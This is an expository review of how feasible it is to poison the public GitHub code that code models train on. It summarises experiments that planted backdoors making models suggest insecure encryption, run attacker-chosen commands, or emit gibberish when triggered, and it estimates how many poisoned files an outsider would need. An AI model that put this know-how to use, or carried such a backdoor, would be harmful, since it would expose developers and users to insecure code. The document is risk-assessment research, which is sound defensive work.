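# Feasibility of poisoning the public code that language models are trained on

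## How public repositories become training data, and what a poisoner needs

A code model is a language model that was trained wholly or partly on source code and that programmers use to complete, write or edit programs. Its developers take much of that code from public repositories, most of them on the hosting site GitHub, where anyone with a free account can create unlimited public repositories. An attacker can therefore attempt data poisoning, which means publishing files in the hope that model developers will train on them and that the resulting model will do something the attacker wants.

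The training half of that plan works, at least in the laboratory. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, added a few specially prepared files to the training data of code-completion models and changed what the models suggested at security-sensitive points in a program. It is less certain that a poisoner's files would be collected and kept. Builders of a large code corpus (the text and code from which training data comes) collect billions of files and discard most of them, and an outsider doesn't decide which ones they keep.

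### Repositories and tokens

A repository, which GitHub's glossary compares to a folder, holds a project's files and the revision history of each one. Each saved change is a commit, which records what changed, who changed it and when. Work can run along several parallel branches, one of which, usually named main, is the default branch. Anyone can make a fork, a personal copy of someone else's repository, and propose changes to the original through a pull request, which the original's maintainers accept or reject. A star is a bookmark or a sign of appreciation. Stars are a crude measure of popularity, but some corpus builders use them to decide which files to keep.

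A license states what other people may do with the code. GitHub's *Licensing a repository* explains that code published without one remains under ordinary copyright, so other GitHub users may view and fork the repository, but nobody may otherwise copy or build on the code. Permissive licenses, such as the MIT license, allow nearly any reuse, so builders of open corpora look for them.

Models process code in tokens, short chunks such as a word, a piece of a word or a bracket. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026), a study of repetition in code corpora, treats 64 bytes, about the size of one edited line, as roughly 16 tokens. Corpora run to trillions of tokens. The AI company Hugging Face built one current corpus, *The Stack v3*, from 224 million GitHub repositories. The version it filtered for training holds about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories.

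During training, the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely. Developers also train many code models to fill in missing code using the code before and after it, so that an editor can suggest completions in the middle of a function. Neither kind of training checks whether the code is sound or who wrote it. If a certain continuation follows a certain context often enough, the model learns the pairing, and poisoning relies only on this ordinary learning.

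### From public code to a trained model

Pipelines differ in detail, but most code passes through something like these stages:

1. The corpus builder lists repositories, for instance from public records of activity on GitHub.
2. A crawler copies them. Usually it takes a snapshot, meaning the state of each repository at the one moment of copying. Chopra describes newer corpora that take the whole history instead, so that a file with 30 versions can appear 30 times.
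3. The builder removes duplicates. Exact deduplication compares digital fingerprints and catches only identical files. Near-deduplication groups files whose text largely overlaps and keeps one file from each group.
4. Filters drop files that have unsuitable licenses or look like raw data or machine output, and other tools mask personal information such as email addresses and passwords.
5. The model developer mixes the code with other material, such as web pages and books, and decides how much of each to use.
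6. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs over this mixture.
7. Post-training turns the result into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers, and often continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as programs that pass their tests.

Public code sometimes enters training after a model has already been pretrained. A survey of the field, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), tabulates the training stages of 23 models with coding ability. Seven were trained from scratch, and the other 16 started as existing models that developers pretrained further on additional data. All 23 then went through supervised fine-tuning. A poisoned file may therefore reach a model that has already learned a good deal about programming, and the file's effect has to survive the later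 training.

### Poison, triggers and payloads

Poison means training examples that an attacker has placed to change what the trained model does. Security researchers worry most about backdoors, which are learned behaviors that appear only when the model's input contains a particular pattern. That pattern is the trigger, and the output or action the attacker wants is the payload.

Schuster and colleagues give an example from encryption. A programmer who encrypts data with a standard cipher has to choose a mode of operation. An old mode called ECB is weak because it encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks still look identical after encryption and an eavesdropper can see the repetition. Suppose a model recommends a sound mode almost everywhere but recommends ECB in files that resemble those of one particular project. Programmers on other projects would notice nothing wrong.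 The trigger is the distinctive features of that project's files, together with the point where the programmer picks a mode. The payload, which Schuster and colleagues call the "bait", is the recommendation of ECB.

The developer might not notice anything either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor, because the bad behavior stays hidden unless a test happens to contain the trigger.

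Triggers need not look like project files. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare two kinds. One is a rare string of symbols, which the attacker must get into the model's input after its release. The other is ordinary text that occurs naturally in the victim's work, such as a company's name in a file path. Ordinary text is more worrying because the attacker has nothing left to do after training. They trained agents that run commands on a computer, and the payload was more serious than a bad suggestion because it was a command that fetches and runs a program of the attacker's choosing.

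Researchers usually report the strength of a backdoor as an attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model produces the payload. The same model could score very differently depending on how researchers count successes. In their headline results, Hu and colleagues give the model 32 tries at each prompt and count a success if any of them yields the payload, reasoning that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times. In their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues count the share of individual outputs that succeed.

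### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker considered here is an outsider who can open accounts, publish repositories and alter their own. They can also alter other people's public repositories if the maintainers accept a contribution or have lost control of an account. They cannot alter the training code, the corpus once the builder has collected it, or the finished model. They also don't know the training pipeline's settings, such as the date of the next crawl, the filter thresholds or the share of code in the final mixture.

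Hu and colleagues assume much the same attacker, who knows nothing about the model's architecture, its tokenizer, the rest of the data or how the developer will deploy the agent. But they make one large assumption in the attacker's favor, which is that the poison gets into the pretraining corpus, at random positions and in amounts up to 0.1% of all tokens. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), which studies poison in the comment sections of web pages, does not assume this. Its attacker can only post, and cannot control which pages a crawler visits or which ones survive filtering. The attacker can run publicly released filtering tools, which seems right, because builders of open corpora publish their methods in some detail and a risk assessor should not count on secrecy.

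Much published work gives the attacker more access than someone posting code publicly would have. The experimenter takes a finished model and a fairly small fine-tuning set, writes poisoned examples directly into the set, trains the model, and tests it. This setup reasonably represents a dishonest contractor. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, who could poison it, but add that the practical feasibility of this is less well studied. For several reasons, the setup is a poor match for a stranger with a GitHub account.

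The contractor's examples are certain to reach the model intact, whereas the outsider's files must first get through collection, deduplication and filtering. The model is also often tested right after fine-tuning on the contractor's examples, while anything it learns from the outsider's files in pretraining must last through all of post-training. The contractor can write poison in exactly the layout the finished assistant will use, but the outsider in Hu and colleagues' experiments does not know even the chat template, the markup that separates a user's words from the model's. A successful fine-tuning attack therefore shows that a model can learn the behavior from a given number of examples, but not that the same number scattered across GitHub would have the same effect.

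Chopra notes that training sets for coding agents replay public repositories at thousands of past commits. Some public code therefore reaches a model after pretraining, when less training remains, and an outsider could in principle have written some of it. Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as usually private and safe, which is a little generous for code.

### Poison count and poison rate

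The amount of poison in a training set can be given as a count or a rate, and the two can give opposite impressions. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or files that the model sees in training, and the poison rate is their share of the whole. If the count stays the same, the rate falls as the training set grows. For example, 250 poisoned files make up 0.25% of a set of 100,000 files, but only 0.00025% of a set of 100 million.

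The attacker's task depends heavily on whether a backdoor requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. If it requires 0.1% of the training tokens, poisoning a corpus of 4.9 trillion tokens would take 4.9 billion tokens. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, so at that length the attacker would have to get nearly three million of them into the corpus. But Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents planted a simple backdoor in every size of model they trained. If a fixed count is enough, the attacker needs only those 250 documents, however large the corpus is. The growth of training sets therefore protects developers only if the required share is fixed. If the required count is fixed, growth may even help the attacker, since a larger crawl can take in more files from strangers.

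Rates also need a unit, because a share of documents differs from a share of tokens whenever poisoned files are longer or shorter than the rest. If the 250 files in the set of 100 million were twice the average length, their rate would be 0.00025% by documents and about 0.0005% by tokens. Counts need a unit too, because a "document" in an experiment on web text is not necessarily a file of code. Hugging Face groups the files of The Stack v3 by repository so that models can train on whole projects, and a developer using that grouping might feed an entire repository to the model as one long document. A finding about 250 documents therefore does not translate directly into 250 files or 250 repositories.

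### How much is needed, and how much gets in

Whether an outside attack is feasible depends on how much poison the training set must contain to change the model, and on what share of the poison the attacker publishes reaches that set.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the goal. A model might learn to produce gibberish after a strange string from fewer examples than it needs to learn a believable bad habit in one kind of file, and an attacker content with one success in a hundred tries needs fewer than one who wants the payload every time. The attack also depends on the inclusion probability, the chance that a published file ends up in the final training set. Ensuring inclusion is the difficult part, but early work mostly took it for granted. Schuster and colleagues thought an attacker could simply publish or change a handful of GitHub repositories, then make sure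 that the corpus includes them.

If an attack needs *n* poisoned files in the training data, and each published file has probability *p* of being included, the attacker must publish about *n*/*p* files. For *n* = 250, that means 500 files if *p* is one half and 250,000 if *p* is one in a thousand. These averages can mislead when the files are similar, because their chances of inclusion are not independent. Near-deduplication may treat a whole batch of similar files as one group and keep only one of them.

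Measurements from the wider web show how low *p* can be for a poisoned comment. Graf and colleagues detected comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. Plain-text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments on those pages, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an inclusion probability of about 0.13%. They judged the route unworkable for text in online advertisements, because the main content of the ads never appears in the extracted text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a real case involving Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages. Two monthly crawls by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had captured 36 pages from one such maze, and the researchers found a single maze page in the matching parts of FineWeb, a training corpus built from that archive.

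None of these figures applies directly to code. Most of the loss in Graf and colleagues' estimate comes from pages without comment sections and from filters designed for prose. A poisoner on GitHub owns the repository and so doesn't need a comment section, but must get past license checks, near-deduplication and, in some corpora, a preference for popular projects.

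## How many poisoned files the experiments on code models used

Researchers have changed what code models write using between five and tens of thousands of poisoned examples. Most picked a number, found that it worked, and did not look for the smallest number that would, so an attacker may need far fewer. In every case, the researchers added the poison to the training data themselves, after any collecting and cleaning.

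### Training from scratch

Schuster and colleagues came closest to pretraining, because they trained their completion models on GitHub code from the start. They took the 3,400 most-starred repositories in a 2020 archive of GitHub, left out very short and very long Python files, and trained on 2,800 of those repositories. One model had the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters, and was trained for one pass over the corpus. The other, Pythia, was an older kind of network that predicts only the names that follow a dot in Python, such as methods and settings, and was trained for 30 passes.

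The number of clean files has to be estimated. An earlier version of the paper by Schuster and colleagues gives an average of 89 files per repository, which would make about 249,000 files.

The researchers used three insecure choices as bait: ECB, a weak encryption mode; SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for securing network connections; and a setting that makes password-based encryption too easy to crack. They made 800 files containing each bait. For ECB and SSLv3, they also made 800 files for each that used the same software module in other ways, so that the model would still predict the rest of the module correctly. They put all of these files into one corpus, so the GPT-2 model trained on about 4,000 poisoned files, or 1.6% of the total.

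The researchers then took about 1,500 files the models had not seen and inserted a line where the programmer has to choose a security setting. In the GPT-2 model, ECB went from never being the top suggestion to always being it. SSLv3 rose from 2.2% to 90.5%, and the weak password setting from 0.6% to 77.4%. The attack did worse on Pythia, where SSLv3 reached 39.5% and ECB stayed at zero.

A backdoor aimed at a single repository used more poisoned files and worked less well. To make the GPT-2 model recommend ECB only in that repository, the attack used 6,000 files per target, half with ECB and half with a secure alternative. ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5% of the targeted files, but also in 22.0% of other files.

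How the poison is prepared seems to matter as well as the amount. In the earlier version of the paper, Schuster and colleagues prepared the GPT-2 poison differently, and the untargeted attack made ECB the top suggestion only 16.2% of the time. The rate for SSLv3 fell from 2.8% to 0.8%.

The researchers added this poison after they had ranked the repositories and filtered the files, so it did not have to pass either step. They made it by altering files from the same 2,800 repositories, so the corpus contained each poisoned file's original and often another altered copy. Near-deduplication could have put the original and its altered copies in one group.

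### Adding 160 files to a fine-tuning set

In *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) set up the experiment that much later work copies. They fine-tuned CodeGen-Multi, a code model that Salesforce had already trained, in versions with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They used 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned, and made up to three passes over the data. They aimed to make the model write code with one of four well-known security weaknesses.

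The TrojanPuzzle experiments compared three ways of writing the poison. "Simple" is the method of Schuster and colleagues, with the insecure code in plain view. "Covert" places the code in documentation text, and "TrojanPuzzle" never shows the model the complete payload. An attack succeeded on a test prompt if any of several suggestions drawn from the model contained the payload. With ten suggestions per prompt, averaged over the four weaknesses and three passes, Simple succeeded on 41.9% of prompts, Covert on 41.3% and TrojanPuzzle on 20.4%. The 2.7-billion-parameter model was slightly harder to poison, with success rates of 35.4%, 34.6% and 18.5%.

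Aghakhani and colleagues also kept the same 160 poisoned files and added clean ones. With 160,000 files in the fine-tuning set, the averages were 36.3%, 34.8% and 20.0%, although the poison rate had halved. For one weakness, they also tested a set of 240,000 files. The best results were 77.5%, 80% and 55%, compared with 80%, 80% and 55% for the original 80,000, so tripling the size of the set did almost nothing to protect the model. They attribute this to the tendency of large language models to memorize rare training examples.

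Some of the attacks' success with path traversal, a weakness that lets a user reach files outside the intended folder, predated the poisoning. The unpoisoned model already produced the insecure code on 12.5% of prompts when given ten tries, and that code appeared 504 times in the 18,310 repositories the researchers had collected. The 160 files made that output more common. The attacks had most trouble with cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run scripts in other people's browsers. The payload for it appeared only seven times in those repositories, and the unpoisoned model never wrote it, so the files had to introduce the behavior.

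The 160 files also came from only ten different files. TrojanPuzzle needs several variants of each example, so the researchers made 16 near-copies of each base file. To keep the comparison fair, they made 16 identical copies of each Simple and Covert base file. They removed duplicates from their collection of 614,901 Python files before adding the poison. Even removing only exact duplicates afterwards would have cut the Simple attack from 160 files to ten. The researchers concede that a defender could filter out near-duplicates, and suggest that a real attacker might do better with more base files and fewer copies. They tested neither 160 different files nor ten files without copies, so it is unclear from the experiment how much of the effect came from repetition.

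Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, kept most of this design. Their attack, CodeBreaker, is mainly meant to hide insecure code from security scanners. They fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter model on 80,000 files, again with 160 poisoned. This time the poisoned files came from 20 base files, each of which supplied seven copies of an insecure example and one secure example, so 140 of the 160 carried the payload.

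When one version of CodeBreaker used a fixed phrase as the trigger, the model trained for one pass over the poisoned data produced working insecure code at least once in ten tries on 25 of 40 prompts with the trigger and on one without it. When the trigger was an ordinary line that imports a web library, the figures were 28 with the trigger and 16 without. With the same number of poisoned files, a backdoor can activate rarely or fairly often without its trigger, depending on how distinctive the trigger is.

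Yan and colleagues also inserted their poison directly into the fine-tuning set. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) does the same, mixing the poisoned files they released with clean files from the same release. Several papers are variations on one experiment, so their agreement on the number 160 is not independent evidence that it is right.

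### Poisoning much larger models

More recent work tests larger models but assumes a different kind of attacker. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters to write insecure code when the programmer's code follows a particular formatting style. They used between 13,638 and 32,706 training samples per weakness. After training on 19,846 samples of code that fails to check its input properly, the 32-billion-parameter model produced code with that weakness in 95% of triggered cases.

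The attacker in this study fine-tunes an open model in two rounds and publishes the result as a secure coding model, so those samples never enter a public corpus. A poison rate would mean little because the attacker assembles the whole fine-tuning set, including harmless counterparts of the poisoned samples. The study shows that a modern model of this size can learn the behavior, but it is no evidence that 20,000 files on GitHub would teach it, or that 20,000 are necessary.

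Tran and colleagues first fine-tuned on vulnerable code from open-source projects but found this ineffective, because the code was of low quality and did too many different things. They had to generate a more uniform set with the unpoisoned version of the 32-billion-parameter model. The effect of accidentally vulnerable code on GitHub is therefore probably a poor guide to the effect of the same quantity of deliberate poison.

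### Looking for the smallest number that works

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, reduced the amount of poison until the attack failed. They studied three pretrained models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, as code summarizers, which take a function and write a sentence describing it. The examples were single Java functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code from popular GitHub repositories. The researchers added a trigger line to some functions and replaced their descriptions with a fixed sentence. An attack succeeded if the model returned exactly that sentence for a new function containing the trigger.

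With 10,000 training functions, one poisoned function had no effect. As the number of poisoned functions increased from three to nine, the attack's success rate rose from zero to over 80% in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of trigger. With 50 poisoned functions, the rate exceeded 95% in all nine.

The researchers then fixed the number at 20 and enlarged the training set. They chose 20 because half of the repositories in the Java collection contribute at least 20 functions, so a single poisoned repository could supply them all. In sets of 100,000 to 300,000 functions, the simplest trigger still worked more than 70% of the time on CodeT5 and more than 60% on CodeT5+. The attack never worked on PLBART. In the complete training set of 454,451 functions, it rarely worked on the other two models either. The six success rates in that set were 14.1%, 2.94%, 2.16%, 0.16%,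 0.02% and zero. The paper's abstract says that 20 samples successfully implant a backdoor in the full set, which overstates these results.

These results rule out the idea that either the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned functions alone determines whether a backdoor works. At the same rate of 0.01%, one poisoned function in 10,000 did nothing, while 20 in 200,000 produced working backdoors in CodeT5 and CodeT5+. And 20 poisoned functions did not work as well among 454,451 as among 300,000. The outcome of a single training run also seems to depend a good deal on luck. The success rate of one kind of trigger on CodeT5 fell to 10% with 250,000 functions, but was above 50% with 300,000.

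Wang and colleagues altered functions in a collection that others had already assembled, so their poison didn't pass through a crawl either. But they put the trigger into different functions, which avoids the problem of copies.

### Batches and repeated passes

Two training settings greatly changed the results of the summarizer study. The first is batch size, the number of examples the training program uses for each adjustment of the model. Wang and colleagues normally used a batch size of 1, so each poisoned function got its own adjustment. In a batch of 32, a poisoned function shares the adjustment with up to 31 clean ones. With ten poisoned functions in 10,000, average success fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32.

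Dilution may be only part of the explanation, because a larger batch size also means fewer adjustments to the model. Ten passes over 10,000 functions adjust it 100,000 times at a batch size of 1, but only about 3,100 times at 32. The models also got worse at summarizing. PLBART's score on a standard measure of summary quality was 18.3 after clean training at the default settings, and only 2.7 at a batch size of 32. Too few adjustments may have kept the models from learning the backdoor as well as from learning to summarize.

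Small amounts of poison can work despite the large batches used in pretraining. Aghakhani and colleagues' attacks succeeded with a batch size of 96. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant the backdoor mentioned earlier during pretraining, which uses far larger batches.

The number of training passes affects success less regularly. With five poisoned functions in 10,000, Wang and colleagues found that the attack almost never worked on CodeT5 and PLBART during the first three passes, then worked much more often. But on CodeT5+, the simplest trigger worked over 90% of the time after four passes and only about 25% after ten. They suspect that the model had by then memorized the five functions whole and stopped responding to the trigger in new ones. With 500 poisoned functions, the attack worked over 99% of the time after one pass.

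Aghakhani and colleagues saw a similar decline. For path traversal, the Simple attack succeeded on 72.5% of prompts after two passes and 45% after ten. A small number of examples may therefore need repetition to work, but too much repetition can weaken the effect.

### The counts side by side

The table gives the main results as counts. An "example" is a file, except in the summarizer study, where it is a function, and in the study by Tran and colleagues, where it is a completion task built from a program. Rates are shares of examples, not of tokens.

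| Study and model | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Attacker's aim | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues: GPT-2 design, over 100 million parameters, from scratch | About 249,000 (estimate) | 4,000 for three baits, of which 1,600 for ECB | 1.6%, of which 0.6% for ECB | Recommend ECB everywhere | Top suggestion in 100% of test files |
| Same model, targeted attack | About 249,000 (estimate) | 6,000 per target, three targets per model | 6.7% in all, 2.2% per target | Recommend ECB in one repository | Top suggestion in 49.5% of targeted files and 22.0% of others |
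| Same study: Pythia, from scratch | About 249,000 (estimate) | 3,200 for two baits, of which 1,600 for SSLv3 | 1.3%, of which 0.6% for SSLv3 | Recommend SSLv3 everywhere | Top suggestion in 39.5% of test files |
| Aghakhani and colleagues: CodeGen, 350 million, fine-tuned | 79,840 | 160, from 10 base files | 0.2% | Four kinds of insecure code | Simple 41.9%, TrojanPuzzle 20.4% of prompts, any of 10 tries |
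| Same model, larger set | 159,840 | The same 160 | 0.1% | Same | Simple 36.3%, TrojanPuzzle 20.0%, counted the same way |
| Same model, largest set | 239,840 | 160, from 10 base files | 0.067% | Path traversal only | Simple 77.5%, TrojanPuzzle 55%, any of 10 tries, best pass |
| Same study: CodeGen, 2.7 billion, fine-tuned | 79,840 | 160, from 10 base files | 0.2% | Four kinds of insecure code | Simple 35.4%, TrojanPuzzle 18.5%, any of 10 tries |
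| Yan and colleagues: CodeGen, 350 million, fine-tuned | 79,840 | 160, from 20 base files; 140 carry the payload | 0.2% | Cross-site scripting | 62.5% of prompts, any of 10 tries; 44.5% of single suggestions |
| Wang and colleagues: CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, fine-tuned | 9,991 | 9 | 0.09% | Return a fixed sentence | Over 80% in eight of nine combinations |
| Same study: CodeT5 and CodeT5+, full set | 454,431 | 20 | 0.004% | Same | 0% to 14.1% |
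| Tran and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion, fine-tuned by the attacker | Not separate | 19,846, including harmless counterparts | Not meaningful | Code that fails to check its input | 95% of triggered cases |

The experiments differed in ways that make their counts of poisoned examples hard to compare, so the drop from thousands of files to 160 to nine does not show that attacks have become easier. Training a summarizer to return one fixed sentence is easier than training a model to write working insecure code that fits the surrounding program. The nine functions were also each used ten times in training, making 90 exposures, whereas the GPT-2 model was trained on each of its 800 ECB files once. And the fine-tuned models could already program before they were trained on any poisoned examples, while Schuster and colleagues' models were learning to program from the same corpus that contained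 the poison.

The success rates also depend on how each experiment measured them. Schuster and colleagues used an analysis tool to restrict the choices to names that belong to the encryption module, so ECB was one of only a few options. The CodeGen models had to write the whole payload unaided, but they got several tries, and the researchers reported the best result from three settings for the randomness of the suggestions. Allowing more tries can raise the success rate a lot. When Yan and colleagues reran TrojanPuzzle with a phrase as the trigger, 14 of 400 suggestions (3.5%) contained the payload after the first pass. Those 14 came from eight of the 40 prompts, so the success rate is 20% if one success in ten tries is enough.

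Yan and colleagues also count an insecure suggestion as a failed attack if a security scanner would catch it. By that rule, the older attacks all score zero. The rule makes sense for a user who scans everything the model writes, but the figures before scanning are more useful to a corpus builder who wants to know whether the model has learned the behavior.

### From a fine-tuning set to a scraped corpus

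These experiments apply most directly to a developer who takes an existing model and fine-tunes it on scraped code. Salesforce made its own Python version of CodeGen this way, using permissively licensed code collected from GitHub in October 2021, and Aghakhani and colleagues copied the procedure. A team that fine-tunes on 100,000 scraped files, makes two or three passes and doesn't remove near-copies has good reason to worry about 160 poisoned ones.

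For a large pretraining corpus, the same number is only a rough starting guess. The biggest training sets in the table hold a few hundred thousand examples, while the filtered version of The Stack v3 holds 173 million repositories. The CodeGen experiments include no later training. They also rely on copies that a corpus builder may well remove, and it is unclear whether this makes the number too low or too high. If the attack worked mainly because of the copies, an attacker would need many more than ten different files to replace them. If a model learns better from varied files than from repeated ones, as Aghakhani and colleagues suspect, fewer than 160 different files might be enough.

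The summarizer study doesn't establish a safe minimum either. One poisoned function in 10,000 had no effect in that setup, but the threshold for a working attack varied with the model, the trigger, the batch size and the number of training passes. Nine is therefore not a reliable threshold for a model with a different task, scale and training choices.

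## Whether larger models and corpora need more poison

Before 2025, research on poisoning pretraining data mostly assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of it. Newer experiments suggest that for simple backdoors the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. But the number needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do, and the largest experiments used general text and a payload much simpler than insecure code.

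### Poisoning a fixed share

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch. They followed the recipe of OLMo, an open family of language models, and trained every model on 100 billion tokens from OLMo's corpus. In most runs, 0.1% of those tokens were poison. Before testing each model, the researchers gave it ordinary chatbot post-training.

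They tried four attacks, each in its own set of models. Three were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may hold private information) or comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was meant to give the model a false belief or a preference for some product. All but the harmful-requests attack had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger.

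Zhang and colleagues used that attack to look for the lowest poisoning rate that works, reducing the rate tenfold at a time from 0.1% to 0.0001%. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

These rates are hard to apply to another corpus because every model trained on the same amount of data. A rate of 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens, so the experiment could not show whether the attack needed that percentage of the corpus or that number of tokens.

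Zhang and colleagues measured poison as a share of the training data and argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of it. They cited an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of OLMo's data, so Wikipedia alone could supply up to 0.27% of the corpus. This argument relies on a single, heavily used source that anyone can edit, whereas GitHub users can freely edit only their own repositories.

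In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated two of the four attacks. They trained models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and ran ten experiments in the same training run to save money. The prompt-repeating attack worked at a poison rate of 0.1%, and the gibberish attack worked at 0.01%, which still came to about 21 million tokens. This is only a partial replication, because they tested the models before any safety training and did not look for the minimum amount of poison needed.

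### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by keeping the number fixed while changing the size of the training set. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a given amount of computing, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount, which brought the smallest training set down to 6 billion tokens.

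This made eight combinations of model and training set. The researchers trained each one separately with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and did every run three times with different random seeds, which produced 72 models.

They used the gibberish attack again. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. To test a model, they gave it 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote, which measures how hard the text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely options. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. This measures how garbled the output is, so the results aren't comparable with the success rates for code models.

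The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's standard run, but only 0.00016% in the 13-billion-parameter model's run.

The runs of the smallest model alone are enough to rule out the idea that an attack needs a fixed share of the training data. In the 6-billion-token training set, 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028% of the data, and the attack failed. In the 24-billion-token set, 250 poisoned documents made up a smaller share, about 0.0018%, and the attack worked.

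The required number could still grow slowly with the size of the training set. Souly and colleagues tried only three counts, so the true minimum could have risen from just over 100 in the smallest training set to 250 in the largest without their detecting it. If the minimum rose 2.5-fold over that 43-fold increase in size and kept rising at the same pace, poisoning a corpus of 4.9 trillion tokens, the size of the filtered Stack v3, would take about 500 documents. The real growth may well be slower, since models of all sizes learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, especially with 500 documents.

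The two studies also agree more closely than their headlines suggest. Zhang and colleagues' attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' 100 documents contained about 168,000 tokens and their 250 about 420,000. Both studies therefore put the threshold for gibberish between 100,000 and a million tokens, although Zhang and colleagues measured it after post-training and Souly and colleagues before.

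### Language switching and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually crude payload, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters that is unrelated to the older completion model of the same name. They continued training from a copy saved halfway through its original training, with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. The attack worked about equally well at every rate once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

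They also took copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and almost at the end, and trained each on several batches of only poisoned data. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, even though the last had been trained on four times as much clean data as the first.

Each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The density of the poison was probably part of the reason. When Souly and colleagues put more poison into each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that training has to adjust the model on poisoned data a certain number of times, and each batch adjusts it only once, however much poison the batch holds. An outsider's files would be scattered through a huge corpus and would rarely share a batch, so density should not be much of an obstacle.

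The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They also trained the language-switching backdoor into OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With all three sets, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

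The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results. If *N* is the size of the training set and *k* the number of poisoned examples, the success rate is roughly

(2/*N*)^(0.9^*k*)

With no poison, the outer exponent is 1 and the formula gives 2/*N*, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, which moves the success rate toward 1. To keep success at a fixed level, *k* only has to grow as the logarithm of the logarithm of *N*. For 80% success, a training set a hundred times larger needs about one-sixth more poison. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is a poor basis for predictions about trillions of tokens. For the Pythia runs, the best fit did not depend on the size of the training set.

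The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the model, had a much larger effect than the amount of data. In a set of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 needed about 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

The position of the poison in the training data also mattered. In the Llama experiments, poison worked best when it was spread evenly through fine-tuning. Poison placed only at the start mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison placed only at the end needed about 100 examples to work, and it failed when the learning rate fell steadily during the run. An outsider can't control the order, and the result for 250 documents assumes random positions.

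### Why more clean data may not help

When a model and its corpus grow together, the poison becomes more dilute, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset the dilution. Dilution seems to have only a weak effect even when the model stays the same size, since four times as much clean data made little difference in their two smaller models.

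A likely reason is that the trigger is a strange string that clean documents almost never contain, so they give the model almost no examples of a different continuation. More clean data can still weaken the backdoor by changing the model in general ways.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied the effect of model size alone. They fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of which (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Larger models learned to give harmful answers and show political bias faster, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes over the data.

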